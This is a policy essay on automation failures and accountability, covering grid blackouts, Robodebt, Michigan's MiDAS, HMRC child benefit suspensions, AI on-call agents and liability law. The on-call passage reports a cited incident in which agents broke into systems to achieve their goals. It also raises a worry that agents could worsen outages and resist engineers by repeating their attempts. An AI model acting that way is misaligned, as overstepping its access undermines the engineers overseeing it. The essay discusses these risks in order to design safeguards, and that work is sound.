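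The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57. Other generators then disconnected to protect themselves from the high voltage, which raised it further. According to the timeline ENTSO-E (2025) published soon afterwards, the system had collapsed by 12:33:24, 27 seconds later. Some accounts give about 90 seconds, apparently measured from earlier in the same minute, but even that was too short for control room operators to intervene.

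The automatic defences did not stop the blackout either. They disconnected customers, which helps when there is too little power but could not correct excessive voltage. Other automatic protection cut the lines to France and kept the rest of Europe's grid running. The investigators want defence plans to cover rapid voltage changes, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that they also want automation to replace manual switching. Automated switching is clearly the right choice for a failure that takes 27 seconds.

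Restoring Spain's grid depended on people. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators must either bring it in from a neighbouring grid or use a station that can start without outside power (a "black start"). Spain did both, re-energising a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and another from Morocco 20 minutes later, while several hydroelectric stations made black starts.

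Portugal had to begin with two black-start stations, and both failed at first. One succeeded at 16:11 and the other at 17:26. At 18:36 a line from Spain returned to service and sped up the work. Operators had restored Portugal's transmission grid by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00. Restoring the transmission grid did not immediately reconnect every customer. Spain was meeting only 43% of expected demand at 22:00, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported 99.95% by 07:00.

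The investigators considered this a fast recovery from a collapse of that size. The recovery still took more than 2,000 times as long as the collapse, and the black-start failures probably lengthened Portugal's part of it. According to Digital Substation, the investigators recommend mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to a station's voltage control or protection. Without the tests after changes, a fault introduced just after a routine test could go unnoticed for nearly three years.

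### How quickly people lose the skill

A black-start test checks the operators as well as the machinery. Bainbridge argued that operators' skills fade without practice, and later research broadly supports this. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training, which puts the average person below roughly 92% of newly trained people. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

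Airline pilots show a similar pattern. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, even when they seldom practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that practice should concentrate on diagnosis and planning. Similarly, a NATS employee may have forgotten how to decide which flight plans matter most, even if they can still type them quickly.

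An organisation can also lose a skill when its experts leave. The CAA's panel warned that virtually all the staff who understand NATS's old flight-data systems will have retired by 2030. That is also when NATS plans to replace the systems, a project it once meant to finish by 2015. If the replacement is late again, NATS could be running software that nobody on its staff knows how to repair. Documents might not make up for the lost knowledge, since NATS described keeping an up-to-date map of its systems as "effectively impossible". The panel considered this a major problem, while NATS had classed it as minor.

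### What drills can show

Few good studies measure whether drills help in infrastructure. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where staff also have to respond quickly to rare emergencies. In *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training*, Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008) compared births at an English hospital before and after it introduced practical training for all its maternity staff. Among babies whose shoulder became stuck during birth, the share injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The improvement was large, though other changes between the two periods may have contributed.

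Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* estimates that engineers with written procedures restore software services about three times as fast as those who improvise, but it doesn't explain how Google measured this. AWS's experience also suggests that written procedures speed recovery, although a procedure helps only if someone foresaw that kind of failure.

A realistic drill can reveal simple problems. During the 2023 failure, NATS's telephone conference system could not cope with all the airlines and airports that needed information. The panel thought proper testing would have revealed this, and recommended regular rehearsals involving the whole aviation sector. An investigation of NATS's 2014 failure had already found too little joint planning for major incidents.

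An operator can learn more from a drill by withholding what a real failure would take away. For example, engineers could try to restore a copy of the system without their usual login service, or while the main expert is on holiday. The operator should time their search for the fault and compare that with how long the stored data lasts. If the data lasts four hours and the drill takes six, the operator has to speed up the repair, store more data or plan for two hours of reduced service. NATS could not simply store more, because its data went out of date.

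Drills on live systems carry some risk, so operators can hold the first ones in quiet periods, when a mistake affects fewer people. A team that rehearses only one failure may become too attached to one solution, and varying the fault helps prevent this.

### Whether AI should answer the alarms first

Software engineers usually take turns being on call to respond to alarms at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, proposes giving most of this work to AI agents. An agent would investigate each alarm and call an engineer only if it could not fix the problem. Companies now ignore many early signs of trouble, such as a 3% rise in response times, because they set their alarms to avoid waking people unnecessarily. Agents could examine all of these signs. Tane is building a product that does this, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

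Anthropic already does something like this for the systems that test and release its own software. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, its AI posts its first findings within 14 minutes in half of all incidents, and has sometimes identified the cause within four. Engineers usually review and approve the fixes it proposes. Anthropic sells the product, and although it acknowledges that the AI is sometimes wrong at first, it doesn't report how often. A failure in an internal testing system is also much less dangerous than one in an air traffic network.

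In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will probably solve many problems, but he worries about complicated failures that an agent tries to fix and can't. Its attempts could make things worse before anyone calls an engineer, who would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done. The engineer might even have to work against an agent that kept repeating its attempts. Hochstein also thinks agents are harder to predict than human colleagues, and cites a security incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems to achieve their goals.

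Hochstein is predicting this and gives no example of an on-call agent causing such a failure. But AWS's engineers had a milder version of the problem with ordinary automation, when the failover program kept removing healthy equipment until they switched the program off. An agent can take many more kinds of action than a failover program, so its mistakes could be harder to recognise and reverse.

The danger Hochstein describes comes from letting agents change the system, but much of their benefit comes from investigating it, so a company can begin with agents that can read records but not alter anything. Tane suggests a sensible trial in which a team compares the agent's conclusions with its engineers' for two weeks. Two weeks will include few serious failures, so the team should also test the agent on past incidents and on faults planted in a copy of the system.

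If the agent does well, the company could let it take a few reversible actions, such as restarting one machine, up to a firm limit after which a person must approve any more. Engineers also need a kill switch for the agent. The agent should run on separate infrastructure, since one that depended on DynamoDB might have been unavailable on the night it was needed.

For a serious alarm, the company should call an engineer when the agent starts work. Waiting for the agent to give up could waste time. In the NATS failure, each hour of unsuccessful attempts used up a quarter of the stored data.

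Agents would also leave engineers with less practice. If a team of eight handles 400 alarms a year, each engineer gets about 50. If agents resolve 95% of the alarms, each engineer gets two or three, and those will be the hardest. The team could keep some routine alarms for its engineers and hide the agent's analysis until they have reached their own conclusions. This would maintain their skills and give the company a regular measure of how often the agent is wrong.

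## Protecting people from wrong automated decisions in public services

An automated benefits system's mistakes are harder to notice than a power grid collapse, which everyone notices within minutes. If the system wrongly decides that a household owes money, only that household finds out, and it may assume the mistake is its own. The agency gets no alert, because the software is running normally. The agency's figures may even improve, since a debt that nobody owes looks like a recovered overpayment until somebody checks it.

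Fast intervention matters less in public services than in trading, because the harm can build up over months. Knight Capital's program made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, whereas someone could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme on any working day of the more than three years in which it raised false debts.

### How Robodebt removed the human checks

Robodebt was an automated scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran to recover overpaid benefits. It followed fixed rules, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes it as "not technically an AI system". A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on it in July 2023. The overview by its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

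The department had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, a difference only started an investigation. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 files a year that seemed most likely to contain a large overpayment. Before deciding whether to raise a debt, they read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

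Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from an employer's income figure alone. It sent the recipient a letter telling her to go online and explain the difference between that figure and the income she had reported. If she didn't reply, or couldn't show that the employer's figure was wrong, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then calculated a debt from the average and could add a 10% penalty. Replying did not always help, because many people confirmed their yearly earnings, which were correct, without being warned that the program would average them.

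The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone.

After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, as many as the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

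### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. She declares her income correctly and owes nothing.

Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the program divides it by 26, which gives A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by half of any income above A$100, it concludes that each of her 13 payments was A$450 too high:

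*13 × (A$1,000 − A$100) ÷ 2 = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850*

With the 10% penalty, she would owe A$6,435.

If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would have been correct. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that averaging was legitimate if other evidence showed a steady income. But people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have a steady income. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to be misjudged because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

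Before the scheme began, the department had evidence that averaging hardly ever produced the right debt. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of them differed. Some of the differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95% of the people owed nothing.

### The warnings and the repayments

| When | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
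| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials removed averaging from the description that went to Cabinet |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports described false debts and a suicide, and the main welfare organisation wrote to the minister | Ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the system had not changed |
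| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal | Officials gave him an untrue explanation |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
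| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's April 2017 report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, criticised many technical problems but did not question whether averaging was legal. Ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was sound, so the weak review did more harm than no review would have. The tribunal reached the right answer, but it did not publish these decisions, and each one cancelled only one person's debt.

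The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, writes that staff were formally responsible for validating the notices but processed many without a proper review because managers set volume targets. Holmes places more emphasis on the scheme's design, which aimed to remove staff from most cases. Both accounts may be right, since the scheme went through several versions.

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund what people had paid towards debts based on averaged income and cancel what they still owed. The refunds came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and the cancelled debts came to A$1.751 billion. A class action brought them about A$112 million more in 2022. Lawyers appealed that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026.

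The Robodebt class action settlement provides A$475 million in additional compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment would be about A$3,800. Lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Anyone who wants an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the first mass letters. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

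### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a harsher penalty. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS software could find people guilty of fraud without an employee deciding the case. When a claimant's information differed from an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could treat the difference as fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

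The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Accounts of MiDAS also often give a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases.

Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. This suggests their involvement helped, although they may have handled clearer cases. Either way, it is indefensible to accuse people of fraud and be wrong nearly half the time. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

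### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began comparing its records with Home Office travel data to find families who had left the country for good. Accounts of the scheme describe ordinary data matching and don't mention AI.

The travel data often recorded a departure but no return. Simon Pilbrow, from Staines-upon-Thames, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of and back into Heathrow. Two years later, HMRC told him it had no record of his return, stopped the Child Benefit payments and asked him to complete a 12-page form, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. Families in Northern Ireland were particularly exposed to this error because many of them fly from Dublin, which is in another country,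 according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.

HMRC could have caught many of these errors by checking whether the parent was still on a British payroll. It had dropped that check because it lacked experienced staff, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), which reports the findings of Britain's public spending watchdog.

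HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries into families' child benefit before pausing in October, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). At least 15,000 of the families, or 63%, were entitled to the money, about four times as many as in earlier figures (The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud*). The *Morning Star* overstates the error by describing all 23,000 as wrongly stripped of the benefit.

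A small error rate in travel records can make a large share of accusations false, because few families emigrate. Suppose that a million families travel abroad, 6,000 of them leave for good, and the records miss 1% of returns. The program correctly flags the 6,000 but also flags 9,940 families who came home, so 62% of its flags are wrong. If a payroll check cleared nine in ten of the wrongly flagged families, about 1,000 would remain, and the share of wrong flags would fall to 14%.

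The scheme still found real overpayments. HMRC estimates that the scheme saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had assumed for the year. The estimated return was £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the government normally asks for. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office considered HMRC right to look for new methods. But HMRC also took more than 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for each enquiry, and a return on public spending would not normally include the hours that families spent proving where they lived.

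### Before the first letter goes out

An agency should begin by confirming that the law allows the decision and allows software to make it. For Robodebt, that would have meant following the 2014 advice. The agency also has to repeat the check whenever the law changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how Australia's job-seeker system kept cancelling benefits automatically after the law changed. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024.

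Next, experienced staff should decide a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answers. Ten cases would have been enough to expose a method as poor as averaging. But even if staff find no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence). At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 letters a week, that would mean 200 wrong letters every week.

A random sample can also miss a problem that affects one group. If one claimant in 20 has irregular earnings, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if the agency finds no errors among those 15, the error rate in that group could still be 18%. The agency should therefore sample extra cases from the groups that the rule is most likely to misjudge, such as students, casual workers and people living near a border.

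The letter should give reasons that the recipient can check. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the program had calculated the debt. If they had listed the income assumed for each fortnight, the woman in the example would have seen A$1,000 beside the weeks when she had no job. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules behind them so independent experts can examine them. The risk that publication could help some people evade a fraud check is a poor reason to hide how an agency calculates a debt.

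The agency should also have to prove that the debt exists. A recipient who doesn't answer a letter may have moved, be ill or be unable to use the website, so silence is not evidence of a debt. In these cases, agency staff should ask the recipient's employer for the pay records, as Australian officers used to do. This is slow and would have removed much of the saving that Robodebt promised, but an agency has no good reason to collect a debt if it can't afford to check that the debt exists.

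### After a decision is wrong

Anyone who challenges a decision needs a reviewer with the power to reverse it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, Polish job centres used a program between 2014 and 2019 that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but in practice they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

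When a reviewer finds that a decision was based on a faulty rule, reversing that decision is not enough. Somebody should also have to look for everyone else the rule has affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing such findings to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that agencies stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly lets them continue.

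Before the program starts, the agency also needs to set an error rate at which it will stop the program. Successful appeals are a poor measure of the actual error rate. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 letters are wrong, but only one in ten people who receive a wrong letter appeals and wins. The agency would reverse 200 decisions, or 1% of the total, although the true error rate is 10%.

A weekly random sample works better. If staff recheck 300 cases a week and must stop the program when they find seven errors, a program that is wrong 1% of the time would be stopped needlessly about one week in 30. A program that is wrong 5% of the time would pass the check in fewer than one week in 100. At half an hour per case, the work would take about four full-time employees, which would cost far less than Robodebt did. Staff should check the sample before the letters go out because, as the EDPS points out, a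 later review may find the harm already done, and it doesn't help people outside the sample.

Finally, the agency should trace everyone affected by a faulty rule and repay them without waiting for them to apply. To do this, it must record which version of the rule decided each case and the information used. Australia refunded debts to about 381,000 people, but only about a third as many registered for the 2026 settlement. The two groups may not match exactly, but a scheme that requires registration will probably miss some of the people who never answered the original letters.

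### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whether the system uses AI or fixed rules. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely on an authorising law, so people's protection depends on the safeguards in that law.

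In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap that Green criticised, in which a decision falls outside the rule because an employee signs it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have escaped the duty to explain the decision, and lenders often could not have explained its scores.

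The same reasoning would probably apply to a benefits agency that stopped payments whenever a risk score passed a set level, even if an officer signed each letter. But the court did not say how heavily somebody must rely on a score for this reasoning to apply. An audit that the EDPS cites found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the program's error rate.

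The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight, which offers no legal interpretation, gives reasons to doubt that a reviewer will protect the person affected. In one experiment it describes, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from AI. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests first. Officials whose managers want savings may do the same, and they are also prone to automation bias. The EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the program's, adding a second reviewer for critical decisions, and rotating auditors so they don't get too close to the agency.

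### The case for and against Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records, so they still cover decisions on many disability benefits. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder to pass off a token human sign-off as oversight.

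Supporters can argue that the old rule encouraged such signatures. If software can approve a straightforward claim in seconds, making the applicant wait for an official who adds nothing doesn't help her. The agency could use that official's time for appeals instead.

The main objection is that most protection now comes after the decision, and only if the person asks for it. In the Robodebt trials, 60% of people never made contact. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could weaken the definition without a new act.

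The child benefit suspensions began before the new rule took effect, so the rule did not cause them. They show that the old wording did not protect families by itself. Whether a decision grants or stops a benefit seems to matter more than whether a person signed it. Wrongly granting a benefit costs the agency some money, but wrongly stopping one can leave a family unable to pay the rent. The looser rule is reasonable for approvals. For debts and suspensions, Parliament should require the agency to keep paying until the person has had a fair chance to reply and an official has considered the answer.

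HMRC adopted part of this after the complaints and now gives families a month to respond before it suspends a payment. The National Audit Office puts annual spending on child benefit at £13.3 billion, or about £160 a month for each family. If HMRC had given all 23,794 families a month to respond from the start, it would have paid about £1.4 million to families who were not entitled to the benefit. That is roughly 2% of what HMRC says the scheme saved.

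## Deciding who answers for the harm

Somebody still has to answer for a failure after an agency has repaid the people it wronged or a company has restored its service. This can mean explaining the failure, paying for it or accepting punishment, and different people may do each. An insurer, for example, can pay even though it did nothing wrong. Punishment is harder to assign, because people normally deserve it only if they knew what they were doing and could have acted differently.

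### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. He begins with ordinary objects. A person who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it.

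A machine that keeps learning after delivery fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that learns by trial and error how to shorten waiting times. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The owner used the lift as instructed. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because learning by trial and error requires some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with harms that nobody controlled.

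Matthias concludes too quickly that if nobody could predict an error, nobody had control. A manufacturer that can't predict which passenger its lift will strand may still know that it strands one in 10,000, and could add a fixed rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge because it doesn't rule out any particular error. But a company that knowingly sold brakes that failed once in 10,000 stops would be responsible for the crashes, even if it couldn't predict which cars would crash. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, which closes much of the responsibility gap.

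Many automated systems also don't learn while in use. Waymo's school-bus defect came in a software release with a known date. A trading model that retrains itself every night is more like the lift, although a person still decides how much it may trade.

Some philosophers think a responsibility gap can be welcome. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), John Danaher of the University of Galway gives the example of doctors who had to ration ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Every option was bad, and leaving the choice to a machine might have spared the doctors lasting guilt. Matthias replies that the choice would still depend on somebody's values, but whose they were would be hidden, and he considers that worse than rolling dice. For public services Matthias seems right, since a person who loses out is entitled to reasons.

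### Elish and the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite mistake, blaming somebody who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, control-room staff shut off emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the staff had no direct gauge of the cooling water and relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

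Elish's other main case is the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people after the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The public heard about this nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, especially if they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

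These are a few famous accidents, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, which may differ from what a court decides.

Some jobs may exist partly so that there is a person to blame. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, argues that a driver in a self-driving car reassures the public that a specific person will be liable after an accident. Research he cites suggests that the driver would need 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, but only a few seconds to touch the wheel.

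### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what it would take for people to control a system that acts by itself. They developed their account of "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons but intend it to apply more widely.

Their first condition, called tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car that stops for pedestrians only at crosswalks is responding to the paint on the road instead of the person.

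The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. No one meets this condition if the programmers know the system's limits but assume its operators will answer for it, while the operators accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

An inspector can use this account before anything goes wrong by asking a company to name the person and then testing what she knows. The account is less helpful in deciding which reasons matter, since a company and a pedestrian may disagree about how hard a car should brake. A system can also be under control and still serve a bad purpose, as Robodebt served its owners' wish for savings.

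### Who answered for the Tempe crash

In Tempe in 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down. The Maricopa County prosecutors had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, replied a year after the crash that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk gave no reasons in the letter, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the office did not explain further. Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

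Prosecutors in Maricopa County then charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge the operator's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The defence also said she had been looking at work messages while the television show played on another phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these arguments.

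*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) states that the operator bore both civil and criminal liability and that Uber bore none. This is overstated, because Uber settled with the victim's family (Fortune, 2019). The settlement suggests that the company bore at least some of the cost, though it is not a finding of fault.

Since Polk gave no reasons, the decision is weak evidence that Uber could not have been held liable. One plausible explanation is that Arizona had few specific rules for Uber to break. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a company testing with a person in the car had to obey existing law but did not have to apply for permission or submit a statement about safety.

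Matthias's account fits the crash poorly. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence in which the software would misclassify the woman, but Uber could expect misclassifications of some kind. People at the company had also chosen to delay emergency braking and to remove the second operator. Elish's account fits the outcome much better, since prosecutors charged only the operator, the person nearest to the accident. But the operator had some control, because she could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. It was reasonable to hold her partly responsible, but not to hold her alone responsible.

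Tracking failed because the software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whether tracing also failed is harder to judge, because the investigators did not identify anyone at Uber who both understood this limit and expected to answer for it. If no one did, Uber should not have put the car on the road.

### A gap in blame or in enforcement

Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap can point out that most accidents involve managers and designers whom investigators can identify. Somebody at Knight Capital decided not to connect a position limit to the trading system, and somebody at Citigroup left a temporary threshold in place for two years. On this view, there are people to hold responsible, but the legal system fails to pursue them. Matthias has moved some way towards this view. He told the Irish Times that the gap was widening, but also that "AI is not our main problem",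 because powerful companies already escape responsibility for much else.

The objection is right about most of the failures in earlier sections, many of which involved no AI. Even the dispute over Amazon's coding agent Kiro was partly about who had given it such broad permissions. But knowing who was involved does not always reveal anyone who deserves punishment. Ten engineers may each make a defensible decision, and those decisions may still be dangerous in combination. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this "the problem of many hands".

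The law can deal with much of this by placing duties on the organisation. It can require a company to pay for harm without proof that any individual was careless, and it can punish the company for lacking a safety process. In Britain, for example, an insurer must normally compensate the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to wait for blame to be settled.

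### Four legal designs

The EU, Britain, California and Montana have each passed laws that place duties on the organisations behind automated systems.

| Law | Who holds the duty | What the organisation must show or do | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation using it | The design allows effective oversight, and the user has assigned competent people with enough authority | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company; regulators can also order a correction or withdrawal |
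| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company that the government authorises to answer for how the vehicle drives | The vehicle drives legally and safely, under principles based on a careful and competent human driver | Fines, orders to fix the problem or compensate people, and loss of authorisation; hiding safety information can be a crime |
| California's driverless-car rules | The manufacturer | The car obeys traffic law, and the company responds promptly to emergency services | Police send a notice of noncompliance, and the state can restrict or suspend the company's permit |
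| Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | The organisation deploying AI that controls critical infrastructure | It has a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards | The act sets no specific penalty |

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The act permits full automation of these systems, but they must be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them. Where appropriate, they must also have built-in limits that they cannot override. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, though awareness does little to reduce it.

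These oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

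Even then, the act will not cover many of the failures in earlier sections. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not apply to Robodebt or the UK's flight-planning system. Trading algorithms are not on its high-risk list, and separate vehicle-approval laws mostly govern robotaxis instead. A government that wants to limit harm from automation should therefore base the duty on what a system can do to people, whether or not it uses AI.

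Britain's act is the clearest about who answers for harm. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The authorised company answers to the regulator instead, and a car with no responsible person aboard also needs a licensed operator. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. But the immunity covers only authorised vehicles, so the safety driver in a trial like Uber's would still be legally responsible for the driving. The act would therefore not have removed the moral crumple zone in Tempe.

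Police cannot ticket a driver when a car has none, so since 1 July 2026 California's rules have let officers issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but a company could lose its permit after a series of them, which probably matters more to a large company. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo took much longer than 30 seconds to answer its hotline. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after the city's Fourth of July fireworks, when the rules had been in force for three days, so prompt communication is not always enough to move the cars.

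Montana's law mainly protects people's right to own and use computing equipment from government restrictions. Its infrastructure section requires the operator to develop a risk management policy after deploying the system, although the policy would be most useful before deployment. An operator could comply by writing a good policy and still have nobody on duty who can switch the AI off. The law would be much stronger if it also required a tested way to return to human control.

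### Looking past operator error

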